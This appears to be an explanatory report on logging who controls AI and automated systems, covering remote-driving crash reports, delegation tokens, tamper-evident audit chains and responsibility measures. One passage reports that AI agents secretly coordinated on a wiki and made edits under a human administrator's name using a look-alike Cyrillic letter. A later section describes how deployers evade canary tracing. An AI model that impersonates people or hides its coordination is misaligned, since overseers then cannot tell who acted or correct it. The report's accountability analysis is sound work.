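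The recording provisions grew out of separate guidance that the drafters moved into an annex. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises that guidance, which calls for timed entries when an automated feature starts or stops, when the vehicle leaves the conditions its software can handle, and when it falls back to a safer mode. It also calls for continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around events such as collisions. In April 2026 the working group agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before such an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Images of the road would help an investigator judge whether a person or an AI system had reason to act, but the remote advice that led to the event could easily have come before those images begin.

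People in the vehicle may also be able to see part of the record. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises an interpretation under which vehicles with manual driving controls would make activation and deactivation data available on their display, though access to the times would be limited.

The draft covers remote staff in much less detail. WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, noted in April that the draft referred to remote functions 19 times but defined only "remote termination". WMG proposed that the next version define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention, as described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. Without these definitions, two manufacturers could log the same event differently. If an entry records that the automated feature stopped at 10:15, you can't tell from that entry alone whether the next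 driver was in the car or in another city. Remote advice to a car that keeps driving itself might not be logged.

A catalogue of remote-intervention functions from the French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate, DGITM (2024), offers material for a better list of values to record. It separates managing a change of operating mode from monitoring the vehicle's state, and both from talking to passengers or emergency services. A recorder needs different values for these functions because only some of them affect who controls the car.

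### Tesla's remote-driving crashes

Companies that run automated vehicles in the US report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on a form with fixed fields and a written narrative. Tesla was the only operator to ask the agency to withhold all its narratives as confidential business information, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. It argued that publishing them would cause financial harm. In May 2026 it released all 17 narratives, two of which described crashes that happened while a person was driving the vehicle remotely.

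Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin that happened under remote control, both with a safety monitor in the car and no passengers. In July 2025, a car would not move forward and the monitor asked for help. A remote driver took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver who took over hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 mph. Both speeds are consistent with the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Markey.

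The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential street and needed help to leave. It went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, damaging property but injuring nobody. Tesla entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" in the field for driver or operator type. Electrek found that this was the first such entry in Tesla's 22 separate crash reports, and that the others either listed an operator inside the vehicle or left the field blank.

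Searching those 22 reports by operator type would therefore find one crash under remote driving, while reading the narratives would find three. Before May 2026, researchers could not have read the narratives, and searching by the field would have found none. Fields that are filled in can also be wrong. In the narrative of a June report, Tesla wrote that its car came to a stop before another vehicle reversed into it, but the field for the car's movement contains "Backing".

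Even the Houston report leaves unclear who was driving when the car entered the slope. Tesla wrote that the car did so while its driving system "was being supported remotely", and that the "remote assistance operator" then made contact with the stump while continuing to recover the vehicle. The remote worker seems to have been driving at the moment of impact, but the wording also allows that the software drove onto the grass with the worker's advice before the worker took over. Distinguishing these possibilities would take two entries in a control-state log, one for entering the slope and one for the impact, rather than one value for the whole crash.

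Electrek observes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, which is expected because companies file these reports only after a crash. Tesla has not published the number of remote-driving sessions, so the three collisions could come from a dozen sessions or from ten thousand. The reports do show that a human caused some crashes that outsiders would naturally have blamed on the software.

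NHTSA has applied to collect crash reports for three more years, with shorter forms that focus on safety-critical information. That information surely includes who was driving, and the agency should reject a report that leaves it blank.

### Why robot training needs a label at every step

Missing labels also distort measurements of how well an AI system works. Suppose engineers run 100 trials of a robot that clears tables. The robot completes 70 unaided, completes 20 after an operator takes over, and fails 10. The success rate is 90% if assisted trials count as successes and 70% if they don't. If the engineers drop the assisted trials, the rate is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%.

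A restaurant that will always have an operator on call can reasonably use the 90% figure. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics research, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) treat autonomy as a separate measure of how far a robot depends on human help to do its task, recover and carry on. For measuring autonomy, 70% is the safer figure, though it may be slightly too low, because operators sometimes step in early and the robot might have completed some of the 20 trials by itself. Its unaided success rate could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, and the takeover log is not enough to narrow that range. Gao, Gautam and colleagues also warn against aiming for fewer interventions, because withholding help that a robot needs can make it less safe.

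Training requires finer labels than evaluation. For example, a robot that issues 50 commands a second might spend three seconds of a one-minute trial pushing a glass towards the edge of a table. An operator then takes over for eight seconds, moves the glass to safety and hands back control. If the only label for the trial's 3,000 commands is "success", a model that learns by imitating successful trials will imitate the 150 that pushed the glass towards the edge. With a label on each command, engineers can give the operator's 400 commands more weight and discount the 150 that preceded them.

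Robotics researchers have recorded who is in control for several years. Sirius, a system from the University of Texas at Austin published in 2022, distinguished the robot's own actions, human interventions and the robot's actions just before an intervention. In training, it gave extra weight to the interventions and discounted the robot's actions just before them, on the assumption that an operator takes over because something is going wrong. HIL-SERL, from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2024, let people correct a robot while it learned by trial and error. It stored the corrections with both the human demonstrations and the robot's general experience, but stored the robot's own steps only with the general experience. In either system, mislabeling a robot's mistake as a human action would turn it into an example of good human work.

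If the delay discussed above makes the log mark a takeover 250 milliseconds late, about a dozen of the operator's commands are labeled as the robot's. This is harmless in most trials, but the mislabeled commands come at the moment of correction, which engineers most want the model to learn from.

Knowing who held control is not enough to explain why something went wrong. Gao and colleagues point out that a gripper closing without securing a cup could have several causes, such as an outdated position estimate, a poor grip or late execution. The log therefore has to include what the sensors detected and which commands were sent, as well as the result and who held control.

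### How the record goes wrong

The operator's console and the machine usually have separate clocks, which drift apart. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million, which is normal for cheap hardware, gains about 1.7 seconds a day. After a few days, a log could show a car carrying out a command before anyone sent it.

Computers correct this by exchanging messages. The car notes the time *t*₁ when it sends a message, a server returns the times *t*₂ and *t*₃ at which it received the message and replied, and the car notes *t*₄ when the reply arrives. The car then estimates that the server's clock is ahead of its own by

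((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) / 2

The estimate is exact only if the message takes equally long in both directions. Otherwise it is wrong by half the difference. If timing messages had the same delays that Motional reported, 300 milliseconds one way and 80 the other, the error would be 110 milliseconds, in which a vehicle at 9 mph travels nearly half a metre. Timing messages are much smaller than video, so their delays are probably closer to equal, but the deployer should measure them. Taking the time from satellites at both ends avoids most of the problem, and a sequence number on each command preserves the order even when the clocks differ.

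A takeover can go unrecorded because an operator bypassed the switch or because the recorder failed. The deployer can catch bypasses by comparing the switch's log with what the recipient received. For example, if a customer received twelve messages but the switch released eleven, someone sent one by another route.

Recorder failures are harder to detect when a log contains only changes of control, because missing entries could also mean that control didn't change. Recording who holds control every second would limit the uncertainty to the time between entries. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Minimum Dataset Specification*, from a British transport research company, notes that air, sea and rail rules already require continuous recording, though each covers different data.

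Regulation 157 prevents the automated system from switching on unless the recorder works. If the recorder fails during a journey, the car prompts its driver to take over. This suits a car with a driver in it, but a driverless car would have to stop. A deployer shouldn't prevent a remote operator from acting in an emergency merely because a disk is full. It would be better to let the operator act, have the console save what it can locally, and mark the period "unknown" in the main log.

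Some AI systems that operate a web browser deliberately pause their recording when the user takes over. OpenAI's Operator, launched in January 2025, asked users to take control when they needed to enter passwords or card details, and OpenAI said that it did not collect or take screenshots of what they entered. This is a good privacy rule because it keeps sensitive details out of the audit trail.

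A user who takes control to pay can also change the order. Suppose the AI system puts one printer in a shopping basket, and the user takes control, types a card number and accidentally changes the quantity to two. The user then hands control back, and the AI system presses "buy". If the log leaves out everything that happened while the user was in control, the AI system seems to have ordered two printers. The software can omit the card number and still record when the user took over and handed back, state that it withheld the entries in between, and save the contents of the basket at both moments.

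## Linking each action to an identity and protecting the record

The log entry for reply 10 in the refund chat shows that the AI system was in control when the full refund went out. The shop can rely on that entry only if the switch could distinguish the AI system from the employee at the time and nobody has changed the entry since. The switch therefore needs a separate identity for each party, and the shop needs a log that even its own managers cannot alter unnoticed.

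### Shared logins

Online services recognise a user or program by a *credential*, such as a password or a secret key. Instead of a password, a program often presents a *token*, a short piece of data issued by a login server. When a person and an AI system use the same credential or token, no one can tell from it which of them acted.

Suppose a salesperson asks an AI system to summarise the firm's open deals. The AI system fetches them from the sales database with the salesperson's token, so the database logs the access as the salesperson's. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a blog post from a company that sells login software, warns that such a log makes it look as if the user carried out the action. If the AI system then exports the whole customer list, the firm may blame the salesperson. A salesperson who stole the list could also blame the AI system, and the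 firm couldn't use the log to disprove it.

The reverse problem arises when an operator works under the agent's key. If the shop's employee sends replies 5 to 8 through the AI system's connection, the log shows all twelve messages as coming from one program. If six employees share that connection, the shop can't tell which of them offered 30%, even once it knows that a person did. When an employee leaves, the shop has to replace the AI system's key to lock that person out.

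The basic remedy is to give each operator and each AI system a separate credential that works only at the switch. The switch can then log which credential was used for each message. The company that hosts the chat service still sees a single account, so its records can't confirm the shop's version of who wrote what.

A displayed name cannot replace a credential as proof of who acted. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its AI systems had used a German wiki to coordinate. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) quotes researchers who found that the systems made some edits under a human administrator's name, in one case by swapping a Latin letter for a near-identical Cyrillic one.

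### Tokens that name both the person and the software

Separate credentials don't show whose permission the software had. Suppose the shop's employee offers a 30% refund, then asks the AI system to issue it in the payment system. The payment log omits the employee if the software uses only its own credential, and omits the software if it uses the employee's.

OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to accounts, has an extension for this. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 8693, distinguish impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the service that receives the token cannot distinguish the software from the person. Under delegation, the token names both. The payment system might receive this one:

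```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "employee-4417",
  "act": { "sub": "ai-refund-assistant" },
  "scope": "refunds",
  "exp": 1781532600
}
```

The "iss" line names the login server that issued the token. The outer "sub" (subject) is the person whose authority the software is using, and "act" (actor) is the software. The token covers only refunds and expires at 14:10 UTC on 15 June 2026, which "exp" gives in seconds since 1970.

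To get such a token, the software sends the login server the employee's token and its own. The server checks both and issues a combined token. The employee's token can also contain a "may_act" entry, which names the software allowed to act for them. But the software's own token is optional in the request, and without it the server can issue only an impersonation token. A deployer can therefore follow the standard and still have logs that show only the person.

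Delegation can also attribute an action to the wrong person if the delegated token lasts too long. The employee authorised the 30% refund, but the AI system promised the full refund on the shop's behalf after the hand-back. If the AI system then pays that refund with a token that still has the employee as its subject, the payment log will make it look as if the employee authorised the larger sum. Cancelling the employee's login may not help, because RFC 8693 does not require a delegated token to become invalid when the original token does. The shop should therefore cancel delegated tokens at each hand-back and give them short lifetimes; the token in the RFC's example lasts 60 seconds.

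When one program passes work to another, the token can nest one "act" entry inside another, with the current actor outermost and the earliest innermost. A service must ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, but an investigator can still read them. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the RFC has no common rules for preserving or checking this history as programs exchange one token for another. The draft proposes six ways to do this.

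A reader also can't assume that the actor is software. In the RFC's first example, the subject is "user@example.com" and the actor is "admin@example.com", which could be a person or a program. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that the existing standards lack a consistent way to classify actors. Until they have one, a deployer can put the actor's type in its name, as in "ai-refund-assistant", and have its login server block human accounts from using the "ai-" prefix.

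For sensitive actions, the record should also name an approver. Auth0 describes a procedure where the AI system requests permission, the user gets a phone notification, and the login server issues a token only if the user approves. The log then contains the request and whether the user approved it, refused it or let it expire. Auth0 sells this feature, but its advice to put one reference number on the request, the approval and the resulting action applies to any supplier's system. Without that number, an investigator has to match approvals to actions by time, which is unreliable when an employee approves several in a minute.

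### Signed requests

Many tokens work for anyone who copies them. A digital signature ties a request more closely to its sender. The sender uses its private key to calculate a signature from the exact text of the request. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. If someone changes "30%" to "100%" on the way, the check fails.

In the refund chat, the employee's console would sign replies 5 to 8 and the server running the language model would sign the others. The switch would check each signature and save it with the message. An investigator could then check the source of a reply without relying on the switch's record of who was in control. For an edited draft, the log would hold the AI system's signature on the original and the employee's signature on the version sent.

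### Following an action through several programs

An AI system often passes parts of a task to other programs. To carry out the promise in reply 10, it might have one program calculate the refund and another pay it. In a flat list of events, that payment could appear minutes after the employee's 30% offer and look like a result of that offer.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a tree of records for such cases. SARC stands for state, action space, reward and constraints, and is a framework for enforcing rules on AI systems while they run. The tree adapts a method engineers use to follow a request through many computers, in which each step links to the step that caused it. An investigator could start from the payment and trace it back through the payment program to the AI system and reply 10. A nested token shows only the route to the current actor, whereas a tree also shows the other branches,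 such as the calculation. Besanson presents the tree as a defence against "attribution dilution", the loss of a clear responsible party as work passes between AI systems.

The evidence for SARC is still thin. Besanson tested it in 50 randomised runs of a simulated purchasing task, and the main results measure how often the software broke its rules, not whether a reader could identify who acted. The tree also depends on every program passing the link along. If the payment program records a refund without the reference to reply 10, the branch ends there. A draft audit architecture posted with the IETF proposes much the same links between intent, delegation, authorisation and execution.

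### Tracing an anonymous AI system to an account

These methods work inside organisations that cooperate. Someone who receives harassing messages from an unknown chat account can't ask for its tokens. If an AI system writes the messages, the company that hosts the language model has logs linked to a customer's account, but it doesn't know which session produced the messages.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting the two with planted signals called canaries. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal where the AI system will read it, for example in a reply to the harasser. The body notes the time and asks the model's supplier to search a short period of its logs. The supplier returns the sessions and accounts that match.

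The simplest signal is an unusual string, such as a made-up returns number. In the tests, a search recovered every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a hacking exercise, provided the string had reached the model. Ordinary processing can remove the string beforehand, for instance when one language model summarises a web page for another. A deployer who wants to avoid tracing can also reword everything before it reaches the model.

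For deployers who try to evade tracing, Chocron and colleagues use combinations of features that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout. In the conversation tests, the authority secretly chose a few of 30 writing patterns and worked them into its messages. The supplier's software then looked for sessions with enough of the chosen patterns. These are the results with five planted features:

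| Setting | Features needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In the targeted attack, the deployer knows all the possible features but not which ones the authority chose, so it rewrites any it finds. In conversations, this defeats the method about four times out of five. Planting nine features instead of five makes the method much harder to defeat. The deployer could also discard every conversation that contains enough of the possible features, but at one strict setting this would remove 84% of ordinary conversations.

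Even a low false-match rate can produce many innocent matches. If a supplier has 10,000 conversations in the search period and one is guilty, a rate of 1.5% produces about 150 innocent matches. Planting nine features and requiring six lowers the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 innocent matches, but the search then finds only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the output as a ranked list for review, and a single match of this kind does not justify suspending an account. The conversations were also synthetic, and in the other two settings the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

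The method doesn't work if the deployer runs a model on its own computers, and it relies on an honest supplier. It also can't trace a completed action unless the AI system read something distinctive at the time. At best it identifies an account, which may belong to a company with hundreds of employees or to someone whose password was stolen.

Chocron and colleagues don't test a complication that arises under shared control. Suppose the customer in the refund chat includes a unique code in the message just before reply 7. The employee writes reply 7, but the model reads the whole transcript before it produces reply 9, so the code still appears in the supplier's log. A match therefore shows that the model read the code, not that it wrote reply 7. To check who wrote it, the supplier would have to compare the time and text of the model's output with those of the reply the customer received.

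### A chain of three entries

The deployer usually writes and stores the log, and may benefit from its contents. If the refund chat leads to a dispute, a manager might prefer the log to show that the employee exceeded their authority rather than that the shop's software made an expensive mistake. According to the IETF draft *AIVS* (2026), common tools for logging AI systems don't cryptographically guarantee that a log is complete, unmodified or authentic.

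A hash chain makes some changes detectable. A *hash* is a fixed-length fingerprint that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives an unrelated one. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format for AI systems, defines the link as

prev_hash(*N*) = SHA-256(record(*N* − 1))

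where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the program first puts the record into a fixed layout so that stray spaces don't alter the result. A real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters. The ones in this example are invented and shortened to four.

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee hands back control | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | AI system sends reply 10, full refund | 7c1e | a94b |
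| 3 | Chat closes | a94b | 05d2 |

Suppose the manager changes entry 2 to "Employee sends reply 10, full refund". Its hash changes from a94b to, say, e630. Entry 3 still contains a94b, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find that the link between entries 2 and 3 is broken. Deleting entry 2 breaks the chain too, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 7c1e.

The chain doesn't reveal entries deleted from its end. If the manager deletes entry 3, the link between the first two entries still matches, and the chat seems to have stopped early. More seriously, the manager can repair the chain after changing entry 2. They replace a94b with e630 in entry 3 and recalculate entry 3's hash, which becomes, say, b718. Every link then matches, as in the original.

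Signatures on the entries stop an outsider from doing this, but someone who holds the signing keys can sign the altered entries again. Sharif puts the time to hash and sign each record at about two milliseconds, so rebuilding a log of 10,000 records would take about 20 seconds.

To expose a rebuilt chain, the shop has to send the final hash, 05d2, to an auditor or a timestamping service when the chat closes, so that it can't retract the hash later. This value, often called the *root*, depends on every entry in the chain. The altered chain ends in b718, so the auditor can tell, without seeing the chat, that it isn't the one the shop reported. To hide the change, the manager would have to find a different set of entries that also ends in 05d2, which would be easy with a four-character hash but is infeasible with a 64-character one.

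The shop has to publish the root before anyone has a motive to alter the log. If it sends roots at midnight and the customer complains at 3 p.m., a manager has nine hours to change the record. Sending one as each chat closes takes little time, since Sharif estimates that a request to a timestamping service takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. A robot that runs all day would need to send one every few minutes. The roots should carry consecutive numbers, because otherwise the shop could send roots for two versions of the same chat and later produce whichever version suited it.

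An outside root exposes a change but can't undo it. If the manager has overwritten the original entry, the auditor can learn what it contained only from a copy of the log kept outside the shop.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif's format combines hash chains with several of the other measures. Every record includes the AI system, its version, the session, and the action's type and outcome. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional. The last record of a session contains a combined hash of the earlier records, which the draft recommends storing in a separate system.

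The second version, dated 19 August 2026, addresses a complaint from developers who had built software for the first. A program could comply with the first version while writing all its records after the event, and such records can't show that a check came before the action. Each record now states whether the program wrote it before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, the draft requires a record before any payment. In the earlier example of a bookkeeper who approves a £900 transfer, this would help show that the software waited for the approval. But the recording program fills in the timing field itself, so the field proves little unless an outside timestamp supports it.

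The draft fits shared control less well. None of its seven action types is a takeover or a hand-back, and the format treats each session as belonging to an autonomous AI system. The shop would have to record the employee's four replies as exceptions to the AI system's work, perhaps between "pause" and "resume" events. The draft does have an optional "human_override" field for the operator's ID, their reason and the action that the AI system would have taken, which is useful for comparing proposed and executed actions. A deployer that adopts the format should require this field in every record, with "none" as a possible value.

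Sharif also recommends that a component separate from the AI system write the records, since it would have "no incentive to omit or alter" them. But the deployer runs that component and does have incentives, so the separation prevents edits by the AI system but not by the deployer. The IETF draft *AGTP-LOG* (2026) has a similar limit. The platform that operates the log signs the entries, so an AI system can't forge them, but this protects an outsider only if somebody other than the deployer runs the platform. AGTP-LOG does envisage that separate logs will witness one another.

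An appendix to Sharif's draft recommends a better safeguard, which is to have someone other than the AI system's operator keep a second, append-only copy of the log and to compare the two copies every hour or day. Under the draft, either a compliance team or an outside auditor could keep this copy. An auditor would be much better in a dispute between the shop and a customer, because a compliance team works for the shop.

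The records hold hashes of the AI system's inputs and outputs instead of the text. This protects customers' privacy, but the shop must keep the transcript somewhere else and use the hash to confirm that it is unchanged. Short, predictable messages can be recovered from their hashes by guessing, although Sharif says that nobody can reverse such a hash to recover the data. If the shop uses a standard sentence to offer refunds, a reader of the records can hash that sentence with every percentage from 1 to 100 and see which result matches the recorded hash. Adding a secret random value to each message before hashing it prevents this.

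The Agent Audit Trail is an internet draft, which anyone can submit, and not a standard. Its only author is Sharif, of the security company CyberSecAI. When Sharif posted the first version in March 2026, the IETF listed it as an individual document with no publication stream and no responsible area director, the official who would guide it through the process. The "Standards Track" label on its first page is the status Sharif is aiming for. The current version expires on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif renews it. A deployer can use its good ideas now, but shouldn't tell customers or regulators that following it means meeting an IETF standard.

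### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A valid signature shows that a particular key was used, but not who or what used it. If the shop's employee leaves their console unlocked, a colleague can send a reply under the employee's signature. If the employee lets an AI system control their computer, that system may be able to use any key stored on it. Conversely, an engineer with access to the model's server could type a message and have the server sign it as the AI system's work.

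A related weakness of hash chains is that they preserve false entries as well as true ones. If a fault in the switch labels reply 10 as the employee's, the shop will hash the false label, sign it and send the root to the auditor within a second. Every later check will succeed, but the checks show only that nobody has changed the label since it was hashed. A careless reader might trust the label more because of the cryptography. A chain also cannot reveal a reply that bypassed the switch and never entered the log.

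Hardware keys make signatures harder to borrow. A small device holds the private key and never releases it, and the better ones sign only when someone touches them, so software on the employee's computer can't sign on its own. But the employee can still lend the device to a colleague, and a device without a screen can't show its user what they are signing. People who have to touch a key for every chat message will soon do so without thinking, so the shop should require a touch for takeovers and refunds and let the console sign routine replies automatically.

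Finding mislabelled entries requires evidence from outside the log. The company that hosts the language model may keep its own record of the model's output. If the shop's log attributes reply 7 to the AI system but the hosting company has no matching output from that time, the label is probably wrong. A matching output is weaker evidence that the label is right, because an employee may have reviewed the output as a draft and sent it. The shop can also test its labels by having a supervisor send known messages through both routes and check how they are labelled.

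Random spot checks work well against widespread errors. If 2% of labels are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 100 entries contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Random samples are unlikely to catch a single deliberate change. If a manager has falsified one entry among 10,000, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it. The shop should therefore check every large refund and sample the rest.

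The employee could also hold part of the evidence. If the console gives them a signed receipt for each takeover and hand-back, they can show that they had returned control before reply 10. Issuing receipts takes almost no extra work and protects the person with the least power over the log, but the receipts should contain no customer details.

### The cost to workers' privacy

A log that identifies the employee behind each message also records how many replies they write in an hour, how long they pause and how quickly they approve drafts. Some of this is useful evidence. An employee who approved a full refund half a second after it appeared probably didn't read it. But a manager can use the same data to rank staff by speed, which would encourage employees to approve drafts without reading them. The shop should use identified records only for disputes and safety reviews, and log each time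 someone opens them.

Sharif's draft recommends that the operator's ID be a pseudonym or a role. A role such as "support staff" gives the most privacy but fails when six people share it, for the same reason shared trading IDs failed at CME. An individual pseudonym keeps the employees distinct. RFC 8693 recommends including only the minimum necessary data in tokens, which may mean keeping the user anonymous or pseudonymous. In the token above, "employee-4417" hides the name from the payment company, but the shop can still look it up.

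Pseudonyms give limited protection in a small team. If only one person was on shift at 14:06, anyone with the staff rota can identify them. Using a new pseudonym for each shift makes it harder to build a profile of someone over months, but also harder to notice that one employee repeatedly exceeds their authority. The shop can have someone outside the employee's line of management hold the table that links pseudonyms to names, and open it only for a specific incident.

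Deletion conflicts more directly with a hash chain, because erasing an employee's name from an old entry changes its hash and looks like tampering. The Agent Audit Trail replaces a deleted record with a marker, called a tombstone, that holds the original record's hash. The later links still work, but a deployer could also remove an inconvenient entry by claiming a privacy request. It is better to use only pseudonyms in the chain from the start, so that the shop can delete a former employee's row from the table without changing any log entry. The log will still show that a person wrote reply 7 and the AI system wrote reply 10, but the shop will have lost its direct record of who that person was, so it shouldn't delete the row while a customer can still bring a claim.

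## Dividing an action that a person and a machine produced together

A secure log can prove that an employee wrote reply 7 in the refund chat and that the AI system wrote reply 10. It helps less when both parties shaped the same action. The producer field then contains "both", and an investigator still has to work out what each party contributed.

### A steering angle that neither party chose

Suppose a powered wheelchair is rolling towards a pillar. The rider steers 10° left to pass the pillar on one side, and the software steers 2° right to pass it on the other. The chair's controller blends the two inputs:

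*u* = *a*·*h* + (1 − *a*)·*r*

Here *h* is the human's input, *r* is the machine's, and *a* is the human's weight, a number from 0 to 1. If *a* is 0.25 and left counts as positive, then

*u* = 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2) = 1

The chair goes 1° left, a heading neither party chose. If the pillar blocks every heading between straight ahead and 5° left, the chair hits it, although either party steering alone would have missed it.

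This way of describing shared control comes from Dragan and Srinivasa's *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), which showed that some existing techniques for helping people operate robots were forms of blending. The formula also covers alternating control, which *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) describes as the special case in which the weight switches between its extremes.

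*a* is the rider's share of the controls, so a 25% share does not make the rider 25% responsible for the collision. The rider's input turned the chair 2.5° to the left and the software's turned it 1.5° back, so the chair went left because of the rider, even though the rider's input had the smaller weight.

Somebody also had to choose the weight. In the user study by Dragan and Srinivasa, the results indicated that it should vary with the context, including how confident the robot is in itself and in the user. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) says that the formula looks simple but computing the weight is usually the hard part. Some designers avoid this problem by using a constant weight. In *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), the weight is always 0.5, which the designers chose by rule of thumb. At the pillar,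 any weight between about 0.17 and 0.58 causes a collision, so 0.5 would have caused one too. The engineers who set the weight therefore contributed to the collision.

The log has to contain *h*, *r* and *a* for each moment, along with a definition of *a*. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for training robots from human corrections, uses the opposite convention, in which a weight of 1 means full autonomy. An investigator who applied that convention to the wheelchair's log would give the rider three-quarters of the control and calculate a heading of 7° left, which would have missed the pillar.

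### The but-for test

Lawyers often ask whether an outcome would have happened but for a party's action. If the rider had left the steering to the software, the chair would have gone 2° right and missed the pillar. If the software had been off, the chair would have gone 10° left and missed it on the other side. By this test, both the rider and the software caused the collision, which seems right, but the test gives no way to divide responsibility between them.

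The result also depends on what the investigator puts in place of the missing input. If the weights stay the same and the rider's joystick is centred, the chair goes 1.5° right and misses. If the software's steering is set to zero instead, the chair goes 2.5° left and still hits the pillar, so the software is no longer a but-for cause, even though the ride being analysed is the same. The better comparison is with what this chair does when one party drops out. Its engineers can find out by switching off the assistance or letting go of the joystick.

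Even that comparison can be difficult, because the two inputs affect each other. The software may use the joystick input to predict where the rider wants to go, and the rider may push harder when they feel the chair resist. If the joystick had been centred, the software might not have steered 2° right at all. The engineers therefore need to rerun the software with the changed input, not just recalculate the formula. Similarly, Waymo's engineers would have to rerun their software with the answer "Yes" to learn whether a remote worker's "No" sent a car past a school bus.

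The but-for test fails when either contribution alone would have been enough. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The but-for test therefore wrongly implies that Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to break.

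### Counting the changes needed

Chockler and Halpern's solution is to ask how much else would have to change before the outcome depended on a given party. If the smallest number of changes is *k*, the party's degree of responsibility is

1 / (*k* + 1)

A party that did not cause the outcome scores 0. When a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning voters scores 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result by switching. When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6.

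The same method works for approvals. Suppose the shop in the refund chat asks both an employee and a fraud-checking program to approve a large refund. The payment system waits for both answers, and both are yes.

| Shop's rule | But-for causes | Changes needed (*k*) | Score for each approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | Employee and program | 0 | 1 |
| Either approval is enough | Neither | 1 | 1/2 |

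Under the stricter rule, either the employee or the program could have stopped the refund alone. Under the looser rule, each one's approval becomes decisive only if the other's answer changes to no.

Under the stricter rule these scores add up to 2, so a court could not use them as shares to divide a £400 loss. They also fail to divide the wheelchair collision. The rider, the software and the weight would each score 1, because a different value for any one of them could have avoided the pillar, such as the software steering 4° right. The method avoids the dispute over what should replace a missing input, but only by accepting any value that changes the outcome.

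The score can also drop for a bad reason. If ten employees could each have released the refund alone and all ten approved it, each scores 1/10, although each did what a lone approver would have done. A deployer could lower everyone's score by adding approvers.

The scores also depend on how the investigator models the events. If the payment system releases the money at the first approval instead of waiting for both, the later approval comes too late to have an effect, like Billy's rock. The first approver scores 1/2 and the second scores 0. An investigator who left the order out of the model would give them 1/2 each. Chockler and Halpern show the same error in the bottle example, where Billy counts as a cause if the model leaves out whose rock hit first. A log accurate to the nearest minute might not show which approval came first.

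A careful approver and a careless one get the same degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages a person's responsibility over the situations they thought possible. Suppose an employee approves refunds without reading them and knows that about one in 100 is wrong. If this refund is wrong and both approvals were necessary, the employee's degree of responsibility is 1 but their degree of blame is 1/100. An employee who noticed the mistake and approved the refund anyway would have a degree of blame of 1.

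On this basis, not reading would be a strong defence. Chockler and Halpern suggest that a legal argument may instead depend on what someone should have known. That makes the measure fairer, but it then depends on a judgement about the employee's duties that cannot be derived mathematically. Neither measure includes intentions. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a later version of the theory that takes account of what is normal, because this affects what people regard as a cause.

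### Measuring how much the person adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of a system's behaviour the machine leaves undetermined. In a simple case, where *Y* is the machine's recommendation and *Z* is the final action, human responsibility is

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*H*(*Z*) is the entropy of the action, a measure of how hard the action is to predict. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) measures how hard it is to predict for someone who knows the recommendation. The score is 0 if the recommendation always determines the action and 1 if it gives no information about the action.

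Suppose the shop's software recommends a refund in half of cases and a refusal in the other half, and an employee makes the final decision. If the employee overrides each recommendation equally often, the scores are as follows.

| Cases in which the employee departs from the recommendation | Human responsibility |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |

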